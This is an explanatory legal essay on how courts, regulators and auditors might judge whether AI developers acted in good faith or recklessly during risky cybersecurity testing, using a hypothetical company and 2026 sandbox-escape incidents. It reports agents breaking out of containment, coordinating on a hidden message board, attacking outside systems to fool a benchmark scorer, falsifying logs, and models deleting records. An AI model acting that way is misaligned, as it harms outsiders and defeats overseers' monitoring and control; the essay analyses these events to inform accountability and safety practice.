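# What evidence should show that an AI developer acted in good faith during risky testing

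## What do risky testing, good faith and recklessness mean?

Risky testing means running or training an AI model in conditions where it could cause real harm, often with its usual safeguards reduced. The companies that build the most capable models do this deliberately to learn what a new model can do before the public can use it, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help an amateur make a weapon. Researchers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. If one damages a stranger's systems, somebody has to decide whether the developer was careful but unlucky or gambled with other people's property. The damage can look the same in both cases, so the decision depends on what the developer knew and what it did about it. Lawyers have fairly old terms for this distinction.

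The safeguards are mainly training a model to refuse dangerous requests and using separate filters to block dangerous exchanges. With both in place, a tester who asks for a working cyberattack gets a refusal and learns almost nothing about whether the model could have written one. But outsiders have ways around refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing before the safeguards are added, to estimate the harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access. The estimate is rough because testers can never be sure they have found everything a model can do.

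The bare fact that a developer switched off safeguards during testing is weak evidence of carelessness, because a developer that never did so would understand its own models less well. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving their evaluation teams, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, which may be a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. They also commit to funding enough engineering time to catch refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. For the dangerous-capability evaluations that its own scaling policy requires, Anthropic tested helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 alongside safety-trained ones (*Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said it left its production filters off during a cybersecurity evaluation to estimate the models'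 maximal capability.

With the safeguards off, developers rely heavily on containment, the technical barriers meant to keep the model away from outside systems. The barrier is usually a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model's commands run. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes limits on the tools a model may use, barriers between the sandbox and its host machine, and controls on the model's network traffic. These barriers are rarely complete. For instance, some tasks require a model to install software, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes giving the company's sandboxes access to an internal service for that purpose. A more capable model also needs a stronger sandbox, and the developer may not know how capable the model is until the test is over.

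The people most exposed to a failure of containment are outsiders who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, OpenAI's models entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Such outsiders have no contract with the developer, but Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that under American law a company already owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. They imagined researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide, and thought the company could plausibly be liable under existing law.

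### The ladder of fault

Liability often depends on the defendant's state of mind. The standard American definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes. People act purposely when they aim to cause harm, and knowingly when they are aware that harm is practically certain to follow. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently when they should be aware of such a risk but are not. The plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* ranks the four in that order, from most to least culpable. Strict liability requires none of these states of mind, so defendants are liable for harm however careful they were.

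An invented case helps show the differences. A company called Larch wants to know whether its new model can break into an office network. It switches off the model's refusals, rents a sandbox from a cloud supplier and starts the test on a Friday evening. One connection in the sandbox leads to a live server where a dental clinic keeps its appointments. The model finds the connection, and by Saturday the clinic has lost its bookings for the month.

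If no reasonable inspection would have revealed a connection, because the supplier's own records omit it, Larch is not at fault, and the clinic can recover from Larch only under strict liability. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. As van der Merwe and colleagues observe, frontier AI development could conceivably join the list, but judges are reluctant to lengthen it. Some scholars want judges or legislatures to go further. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes strict liability offenses for developers where the harm is public or systemic. Geistfeld (June 2026) reports that many tort scholars think the opacity of AI decision-making will ordinarily make negligence infeasible to prove.

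Now change the connection to one that a routine scan would reveal, and suppose nobody ran the scan because two teams each thought the other had. That is negligence. (In a civil suit an ordinary lapse of care is enough. The Model Penal Code reserves criminal negligence for a gross one.)

Suppose instead that somebody did run the scan. The test lead is reckless if they read the result on Thursday, understand that the model may well reach a live server, and go ahead anyway because a repair would take the weekend. If two practice runs had also ended at the clinic's server, the test lead would know that a third was practically certain to end there too. If the test lead leaves the connection open because a break-in at a real business will impress the board, the harm is purposeful.

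The distinction between negligence and recklessness matters most for risky testing. Few people think AI developers want their models to attack strangers, so purpose will seldom be in dispute. Recklessness is also the minimum a prosecutor must prove under the *Model Penal Code* when a criminal statute does not specify a mental state.

Knowingly taking a substantial risk is reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's Reporter, its principal drafter, on a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient. The surgeon is not reckless if he or she reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. Larch's test lead has no such justification, having run the risk to save a weekend. A developer might have one if the test were the only way to learn whether a model customers were already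 using could do the same thing, and if the developer had closed every connection it could. The Reporter conceded that nobody can reduce this judgment to a formula. The jury has to weigh the conduct and decide whether to condemn it.

"Consciously" is harder still, because recklessness means different things in criminal and civil law. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), which arose from a prisoner's claim that officials had failed to protect the prisoner from assault. In civil law, a person is generally reckless in the face of an unjustifiably high risk "either known or so obvious that it should be known". In criminal law, the person must generally have been aware of the risk. The Court chose the criminal meaning for claims like the prisoner's, but said a jury may infer that an official knew of a risk because it was obvious, though it need not. An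 official who strongly suspects the truth and declines to confirm it can't use that ignorance as a defense. A test lead who sees an email headed "sandbox has live connection", guesses what it contains and leaves it unopened is in much the same position as one who reads it.

It is harder to establish what a company knew because its knowledge is scattered. If an engineer at Larch read the scan but the test lead never heard of it, it is unclear whether Larch knew. The Model Penal Code's definition of a "person" includes corporations where relevant, but in *Farmer* the Supreme Court noted the conceptual difficulty of searching for a governmental entity's subjective state of mind, and corporations raise a similar problem. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes looking at the systems through which a company informs itself. On that view, a company that deploys a high-stakes AI system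 with no procedure for validating it can count as reckless, and one that fails to build the standard audits can count as negligent. Courts have not settled on this scholarly proposal.

*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that claimants in American product cases can already use a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses to prove what it knew or could foresee. The scan report might have saved the clinic, but if the test lead ignores it, it also becomes evidence that Larch was reckless rather than negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that fear of this could discourage companies from investigating their risks or writing them down. They suggest several remedies, including a rule that treats the investigation itself as evidence of care.

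### Two meanings of good faith

In law, good faith can mean either honest belief or honest belief that is also reasonable. American commercial law has moved from the first meaning toward the second. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for business transactions, once defined good faith as honesty in fact, with an exception that held merchants to the fair-dealing standards of their trade, according to *Official Comments to Article 1* from CALI, a publisher of legal teaching materials. The current general definition, in CALI's *Article 1 Sections*, is "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing".

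In another version of the Larch example, the test lead skips the scan, sincerely believing the sandbox is sealed because it held every earlier model. Larch acted in good faith if honest belief is enough, but probably not if the belief must also be reasonable, because past success is a poor guide when the new model is better at hacking. The *Model Penal Code* defines a reasonable belief as one the person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding, and the test lead has been at least careless. Yet under the test in *Farmer*, officials could escape liability if they believed, even unsoundly, that a risk was insubstantial.

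Even the stricter commercial definition does not impose a duty of care. CALI's *Official Comments to Article 3* explains that fair dealing concerns the fairness of conduct, not whether someone took ordinary care. Larch could treat its supplier and the clinic fairly and still be negligent. For AI testing, a more useful definition of good faith is an honest purpose and a real effort to avoid harm. Some rules also require that the conduct was reasonable.

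The choice of meaning also determines what evidence is worth collecting. Honesty depends on what the people involved thought at the time, so messages and notes from before the test bear directly on it. To judge reasonableness, a court also needs facts about the circumstances, such as what other developers did at the time, what a scan would have cost, and how the new model differed from the old one.

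### Safe harbors, defenses, presumptions and lighter penalties

A legislature can reward good faith in several ways, some of which help developers much more than others. The most generous is a safe harbor, a rule that protects conduct meeting stated conditions from some or all liability. For example, a statute might protect any developer that files its test plan ten days before a test and scans its sandbox on the day of the test. If Larch did both, and the statute protected it from all liability, the clinic's claim would fail, however careless Larch was in other respects. Usually the developer must show that it met the conditions, though a legislature can require the claimant to show that the developer did not.

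Without such a statute, compliance with regulations is only evidence of reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of making compliance a shield against liability. Safety practice in AI is still young, and a shield conditional on today's standards would weaken a company's reason to exceed them.

An affirmative defense adds a further fact, which the defendant must raise and prove, without refuting the claimant's or prosecutor's case. The *Model Penal Code* has one for people who break the law because they reasonably relied on an official statement of it that later turns out to be wrong. The defendant must prove this defense by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Who has the burden of proof can decide the case when records are incomplete. Suppose Larch's logs are missing and the remaining evidence is evenly balanced. Larch wins if the claimant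 must prove that Larch was reckless, but loses if Larch must prove that it acted in good faith.

Under a presumption, one side proves certain basic facts, and a conclusion follows from them unless the other side rebuts it. Legal systems differ on whether rebuttal requires only some contrary evidence or proof that the conclusion is wrong. For example, the EU's Code of Practice says its measure on responsibility for systemic risk is "presumed to be fulfilled" if a company has, as appropriate to its risks, assigned oversight to a board committee or independent body, given executives ownership of the risks, appointed a senior risk manager with no product duties, and arranged for internal audit and suitable outside assurance. A company can document these arrangements quickly, but they provide little evidence of what happened during a particular test.

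A reduced penalty is the weakest of the four, since the developer is still liable and good faith affects only how much it pays or how serious its offense is. Under the Model Penal Code, when the grade of an offense depends on the offender's state of mind, a prosecutor seeking the higher grade must prove the worse state of mind. When a developer seeks a lower fine, however, it must commonly provide the favorable evidence itself.

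### A regulator, a court and an auditor

Who is judging matters as much as the rule. A regulator deciding whether a company is fit to continue testing is concerned mostly with the future, and need not wait for an accident. *Farmer* is again a useful analogy, though it concerned prison officials. The Supreme Court held that when a claimant seeks an order preventing future harm, defendants should be judged on their "current attitudes and conduct". Even officials who were culpable when the suit began could avoid an order by proving that they had changed and would not slip back. By the same reasoning, a regulator might let Larch resume testing once the company has replaced its sandbox and its test lead.

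None of that would help Larch against the clinic. A court hearing a damages claim has to decide whether Larch is liable for this loss, and repairs made the following month do not undo it. The court also needs proof that the developer's conduct caused the claimant's injury, which a regulator can often do without. A developer with very bad practices may never face such a claim if those practices injure no one.

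An auditor has the narrower task of checking whether a company's practices match its claims. If Larch had told the public that it tests only in fully isolated environments, the live connection would make that statement false even if the model had never found it. But an auditor can hold a company only to what it has said, and many developers have not said much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that the policies tended to promise to develop mitigations without specifying them in advance, which limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materializes. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal audit.

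## What happened in the 2026 test escapes, and what did the records show?

OpenAI's July 2026 tests are probably the best-documented case of risky testing that harmed outsiders, and OpenAI wrote most of the documents. Its August 26 technical report gives the times of its models' main actions to the minute. The report is much less exact about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided, and fault depends on those facts.

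The tests used agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task with software tools. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access and intended most of them to work alone. But the agents installed software from an internal package service that was connected to the internet.

### From the first warning to the restart

In May, during training runs for new research models, agents began leaving one another messages on the package service, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the service for messages and also saw forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said whom the team told.

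On June 27, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They worked out that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

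The agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service a day earlier. Responders discovered this on July 5, after the volume of agent activity had crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of the next day, it had blocked the route the agents had used, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, according to a summary OpenAI released with the technical report. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

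According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. But an internal team had seen an agent using the board in May, and responders had identified it on June 27. Some people at the company had the information, but those who most needed it apparently did not. Larch had the same problem when its test lead never heard of the scan.

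### The intrusion and its discovery

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the public internet again, having got past containment through further flaws in the package service. They set up a new message board the same day. Between July 11 and July 13, without being told to by anyone at OpenAI, they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, and took some private data and four private code repositories.

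The best figures for the scale come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They put the number of these agents that took part in the attack at about 700. Many had been given benchmark tasks that could not be completed as intended. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, running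 without its usual filters against hacking.

Seven hundred agents worked over three days, so there was a lot to notice. OpenAI already had monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many of its major training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later found that a version of the monitors revised in light of the incident would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The version it had in July might have done worse. Still, OpenAI had a relevant precaution available and did not use it.

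Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, concerned unusual activity on its internal systems, which agents were by then attacking as well. Between the alert and 17:37, when responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on July 21. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports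 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists the delay of about a week before this disclosure among the main findings.

If the agents had left OpenAI's internal systems alone, that alert might never have come. Hugging Face might still have made the connection itself, since its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

### The case for good faith

Several facts count in OpenAI's favor. It had built containment and said it had tested and validated the sandbox. It reported the first flaw to JFrog before it knew of any harm to Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of a link, and went public a day later. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand transcripts of agents' work and invited the investigators back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data. Platformer,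 a technology newsletter, pointed out that nothing required OpenAI to make so much detail public.

Most of this happened after the damage, and candor in August is poor evidence of what anyone believed on July 7. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI is fit to run such tests now would still be reasonable to give it weight.

OpenAI also took a while to be candid. Its first public statement, on July 21, described the test environment as "highly isolated" and left out the May observations, the June alert and the compromise that responders had found on July 5. The company called its findings preliminary, but someone reading the statement in July would have supposed that the escape came without warning.

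### The case for recklessness

Early suggestions that OpenAI was reckless rested on the design of the test. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert of August 3, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) thought a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk by having a highly capable model attempt hacking with its safeguards off and a restricted internet connection. That argument is too broad, because the same description would fit many careful evaluations. The warnings that OpenAI disclosed three weeks later are stronger evidence of recklessness.

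Axios reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a warning is careless, but failing to act on one that somebody understood can be reckless. The late discovery of the breach is evidence of carelessness at most, since nobody can consciously disregard an intrusion they have not noticed. The June 27 decision is harder to classify, because the on-call staff knew that agents were misusing the package service but may have expected the trouble to stay inside OpenAI's own network.

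OpenAI's decision to restart cybersecurity tests on July 7 looks worst. Two days earlier, it had found that agents had used a flaw new to OpenAI to take control of a service connecting its sandboxes to the outside. The company then resumed the tests with a repaired version of the same service, still without the reasoning monitors. The next escape used different flaws. OpenAI could hardly have predicted which ones, but by July 6 it had good reason to think that its models could find more. Reporting the flaw to JFrog was responsible, but the report also establishes a date by which OpenAI knew that its models had found a new flaw in that software.

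OpenAI's best defense is that it believed it had solved the problem. It had removed the shared credentials from new research runs, blocked the vulnerable route and restricted what agents could request from the service. Under the test in *Farmer*, that belief, if honest, would rule out recklessness even if it was unsound, but it would not rule out negligence.

Rebuilding the service could not undo what the research model had already learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior. OpenAI wrote that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood" when the tests resumed.

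How much blame the person who approved the restart deserves therefore depends largely on what they had read. If they knew about the internet access in May and the finding of June 27, and realized that the agents might well get out again, they were in much the same position as Larch's reckless test lead. If they had read only about a security fault that engineers had since repaired, they were at worst careless.

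OpenAI conceded more in its summary than in the technical report it published the same day. In the report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote "should have" instead, which comes close to admitting a lapse of care. OpenAI did not admit in either document that anyone saw the danger at the time.

### What OpenAI has not published

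In its August accounts, OpenAI did not name whoever approved the restart or publish any reasoning from the time. It listed the repairs without explaining why anyone thought them sufficient, or whether anyone had proposed waiting. It gave no reasons for the on-call staff's advice on June 27 and did not say whether they raised the matter with anyone more senior. OpenAI said it had tested the sandbox but gave no date, method or result, so outsiders cannot tell whether those tests involved a model as capable as the one that escaped. It is also unclear whether someone chose to run these evaluations without the reasoning monitors or nobody thought to turn them on.

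Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the agents received. According to METR's outline of the instructions, agents had to attack the target through one specified flaw and would fail if they used another approach. The exact wording matters because an explicit instruction to leave outside systems alone would be some evidence of care.

METR's review does not document the missing decisions, because OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were outside the agreed scope and nearly all the transcripts METR read date from July 7 or later.

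Even the logs require some caution. METR found that agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently as small experiments in fooling the scorer. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two organizations may mean different logs, but METR could not address the difference because it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

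OpenAI may hold records that it has not published. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards before making it, including the risk assessment, the containment they are relying on and the people who approved it. If OpenAI has such a document for July 7, it may become public through the state attorneys general who have demanded or asked that the company preserve records. But there may not be much to find. The reforms OpenAI announced in August include clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that the rules were unclear in July.

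### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, describes how its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. (Meta, according to Axios, also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.)

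The Anthropic incidents occurred in test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Anthropic attributed the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. A model looking for a fictional target could therefore find a real one. In the incident whose impact Anthropic considered most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 real systems ran harmful software that a model had published.

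This closely resembles the version of the Larch case in which two teams each think the other has run the scan. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs live and reviewed transcripts more thoroughly. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, and that its improvements to monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those in third-party environments.

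In its July account, Anthropic contrasted Claude, which had used an open connection, with OpenAI's models, which had exploited a novel flaw. The difference may reflect well on Claude, but it doesn't reflect well on Anthropic, because an open connection is much easier to find in advance than a flaw nobody knows about.

Anthropic has the advantage that its published account describes nothing like the July 7 restart, and no earlier warning that staff saw and set aside. By that account, its fault looks like negligence. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, knowing only that models might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified its partner and the affected organizations on July 27. Caution was easier for Anthropic, two days after OpenAI had shown what could happen, than for OpenAI's on-call staff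 in June. But both companies could have stopped first and investigated afterwards.

Anthropic had held much of the evidence for months. The earliest incidents in the July account date from April. In all four runs of the Opus 4.7 case, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but apparently nobody had read it. Anthropic said that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. A complete log is therefore weak evidence of what a company knew unless there is also a record of who read it.

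Anthropic soon had to correct the July account. Its first search, of 141,006 runs, had missed some transcripts with internet access. The company found them in August while assembling files for an independent METR review, and identified a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. In its later assessment, Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account had mentioned neither action.

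Anthropic withdrew part of its explanation too. In July it had said that the models treated real systems as targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now said that it should not have made such strong claims on the basis of what the models wrote, and concluded that they had interpreted evidence selectively and behaved recklessly. (Recklessness here describes the models' conduct. It does not settle whether the developer was reckless.)

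Both companies' first accounts made them look better than their later ones did. This doesn't necessarily mean either company was dishonest, since each wrote its first account within days of discovering the incident and published the less flattering facts itself. But courts and regulators have a reason to prefer records made before an accident to explanations written after it.

Anthropic explained more fully than OpenAI why it thought it could resume testing. Before restarting its internal cybersecurity tests, it deployed a live monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched recent transcripts for similar failures and moved its high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. It asked outside partners to verify the sandbox before every evaluation and to confirm that each task is solvable in principle. An auditor could check whether Anthropic took these steps.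 Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not name the person who approved the restart.

All four incidents arose in environments from the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than as separate model failures. This doesn't settle which company should have checked the connection. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", in which reviews look for causes without faulting individuals. Engineers have good reason to speak more freely in such reviews. But a court choosing between negligence and recklessness needs to establish who knew what, and when, and a blameless account can easily leave that out.

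## Which legal claims depend on the developer's state of mind?

A prosecutor usually has to prove what a developer knew or intended, but a business suing over its losses often doesn't, and under strict liability state of mind hardly matters. Evidence of good faith can therefore decide one case and make little difference in another about the same test. Of the American laws that might apply to an escaped model, the federal computer-crime statute depends most on state of mind.

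### Three ways to damage a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Its section 1030(a)(5), in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, defines three offenses for damaging other people's computers.

| Offense | What the defendant does | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum prison term, first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly sends a program, code or command | Intends it | 10 years |
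| (B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization | Reckless | 5 years |
| (C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization | None required, but the victim must also suffer a loss | 1 year |

The five- and ten-year maximums apply only if the offense causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Deleting a clinic's bookings counts as damage and reading them probably doesn't, although obtaining information through intentional unauthorized access is a separate offense. OpenAI reported that agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories during the July intrusion, which looks like damage to integrity. The Act's definition of "person" includes corporations, so a developer could in principle be the defendant.

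In offense (B), recklessness applies only to the damage; the access must be intentional. Suppose Larch's test lead has read that probes like this one often crash old machines, but deliberately sends the model into the dental clinic's server anyway, planning only to look around. If the server crashes and the bookings disappear, the lead has committed offense (B) by accessing the server intentionally and damaging it recklessly. In the earlier version of the story, the lead left a connection open to save a weekend and risked the model getting in. The wording of (B) does not obviously cover recklessness about access.

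Cohen and colleagues base their recklessness argument on (B). But (B) also requires intentional access, which recklessness would not establish even if a test like OpenAI's was reckless. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court held that the claimant had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update unintentionally damaged a car. That case differs because Porsche chose to send the update, while nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

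### Can a company intend access that its agents chose?

No court had ruled on criminal liability for hacking by autonomous agents when the law firm Alston & Bird published *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), which considers three situations. If someone tells an agent to break into a stranger's network, the agent is a tool and the person intends the access. If someone gives a capable agent a vague goal, a court may ask whether a break-in was so foreseeable that deploying the agent amounted to knowingly taking part in it. If the agent does something nobody anticipated, intent is very hard to prove.

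OpenAI's tests fall between the vague goal and the complete surprise. The company told its agents to exploit software flaws, but only in assigned targets. In discussing the complete surprise, Alston & Bird assumed that the agent had caused no similar incidents before, and thought that ignored warnings could change the analysis. The firm wrote on July 30, four weeks before OpenAI published its account of the May and June warnings.

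Those warnings would help a prosecutor prove knowledge more than intention. A prosecutor might also argue that a test lead who avoided opening the warning email was willfully blind. But willful blindness substitutes for knowledge, and offenses (B) and (C) require intentional access. The Senate committee that reported on the 1986 Act wrote that it meant to punish intentional intrusions rather than mistaken, inadvertent or careless ones.

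There is a respectable opposing argument that courts sometimes treat people as intending a result they know is practically certain to follow from their actions, even if they don't want it. If two practice runs had ended at the clinic's server, a court might well conclude that Larch intended the access in the next one. On the published record, OpenAI's restart on July 7 doesn't meet that standard. The company had repaired the flaw it knew about, and another escape was a serious possibility but not a practical certainty.

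A civil case comes closer to holding a company responsible for what its agents access. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon complained that Perplexity's AI-powered browser, Comet, was entering customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but after Amazon had forbidden it. According to Alston & Bird, the court applied ordinary computer-access law to the agent's conduct, found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction. The injunction was on hold pending appeal when the firm wrote. The court did not ask whether a person had directed each visit, but Perplexity was offering a product meant to visit Amazon and had received an express objection. OpenAI would be in a similar position if Hugging Face had traced the attack on July 12 and asked OpenAI to stop, and OpenAI had left the agents running.

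### The experiment that escaped in 1988

The best-known precedent also involves an escaped experiment. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a self-replicating program meant to expose weak security on computer networks. It spread much faster than he expected. According to Casebriefs, a study site for law students, Morris tried to stop the worm, but it still did significant damage to computers around the country.

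The statute at the time covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and caused at least $1,000 of loss by damaging information or preventing its use. Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended to cause the harm as well as to gain access. The Second Circuit rejected that argument and upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Offense (C) now works in much the same way. A person who deliberately breaks in is guilty if harm and loss follow, even if they had a public-spirited reason and did not want to do harm.

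*Morris* therefore supports a case against a developer that points a model at a real system hoping to do little damage, but it is much weaker support for a case against a developer whose model escaped. Morris's experiment was to have his worm enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI put its agents in a sandbox to keep them out of such computers. The worm also followed instructions Morris had written, while the agents chose Hugging Face as a target and worked out how to get in.

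Other early cases also offer little guidance on the argument a developer would make, that it never intended the access. Kerr observed in a *New York University Law Review* article that defendants had contested the mental element of these statutes only where the statute also required damage. They conceded that they knew the access was unauthorized but denied meaning any harm. The Ninth Circuit, for example, rejected that defense in *United States v. Sablan* (1996).

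Evidence about access therefore matters more under the CFAA than evidence of good motives. An instruction telling the model to leave outside systems alone would help the developer, as would dated results from an attempt to break out of the sandbox. A message in which the test lead hopes to see whether the model "gets out" would badly hurt the developer's case. The documented risk analysis that Cohen and colleagues recommend could be a defense to recklessness under (B), but it would not be a defense to causing damage under (C), because the prosecutor need not prove any state of mind about the damage.

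In June 2026 President Trump ordered the U.S. Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may make a prosecution more likely, but it does not change the elements of the crime. British prosecutors would face a similar difficulty. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offense in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorized access, and suggests that legislators may have left a gap where someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that does harm.

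Victims can also sue someone who violated the CFAA, but they too would have to prove intentional access. The Act does not allow civil claims under it for negligent software design, so if Hugging Face's complaint is that OpenAI built an insecure sandbox, it would have to sue under ordinary negligence law.

### Negligence and the price of a precaution

An honest belief that a test is safe is no defense to negligence if a reasonable developer would have known better. The usual way of making "reasonable" more precise comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss if the accident happens (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

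B < P × L

Suppose Larch could monitor a series of tests live for $2 million, and an escape would cost outsiders $500 million. The expected loss exceeds the price of monitoring when the chance of an escape is above 0.4 percent. If the chance is 0.2 percent, the expected loss is $1 million, so leaving out the monitoring is defensible. Then an engineer reports that the model has reached the internet in a practice run, and a sensible estimate rises to 2 percent. The expected loss is now $10 million, and going ahead without monitoring is negligent.

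This calculation assumes that monitoring always works. If it would stop only half of all escapes, the expected benefit halves, and monitoring pays for itself only if the chance of an escape is at least 0.8 percent. At 2 percent, Larch should still buy it. The loss, L, must also include the harm to strangers. If Larch counts only its own legal bills and embarrassment, it will underestimate L and buy too little protection.

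A warning raises the probability that a reasonable developer would use from then on, so a record of when each warning arrived and who received it can decide the case. Larch's sincere belief that the chance was still 0.2 percent won't help if the engineer's report should have led it to raise that estimate. A dated estimate with reasons is more useful, because a court can check whether the reasons were sound when Larch wrote them down. The same reasoning works against OpenAI, because it already had reasoning monitors, and extending them to the July tests was probably much less of a burden than building them.

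Nobody has reliable figures for P and L, and juries rarely multiply them, so courts look at more tangible evidence. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and they often treat failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence. Defendants usually escape liability for injuries that nobody could have foreseen, but foreseeability is a fairly flexible concept. Mishcon de Reya expects the next developer in OpenAI's position to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape.

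Hugging Face would also have to show a kind of harm that the general duty of care covers. That duty protects people and their property, and gives more limited protection against other injuries. Stolen files and a week of engineers' time may not clearly count as harm to people or property, even if the carelessness is plain.

### Gross negligence and punitive damages

Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care, which California courts also describe as the lack of even scant care. Unlike recklessness, it does not require awareness of the risk. No multiple of B marks the point where an ordinary lapse becomes a gross one. The distinction can matter a lot between companies that have a contract. If Larch and its cloud supplier have agreed not to sue each other for negligence, a California court will generally not enforce that agreement against a claim of gross negligence.

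Here, evidence of a real effort can help a developer that has failed the ordinary test. A developer that scanned its sandbox but missed one connection and left the logs unread over the weekend was careless, but it did take some care. It is much harder to argue that a developer that never checked took any.

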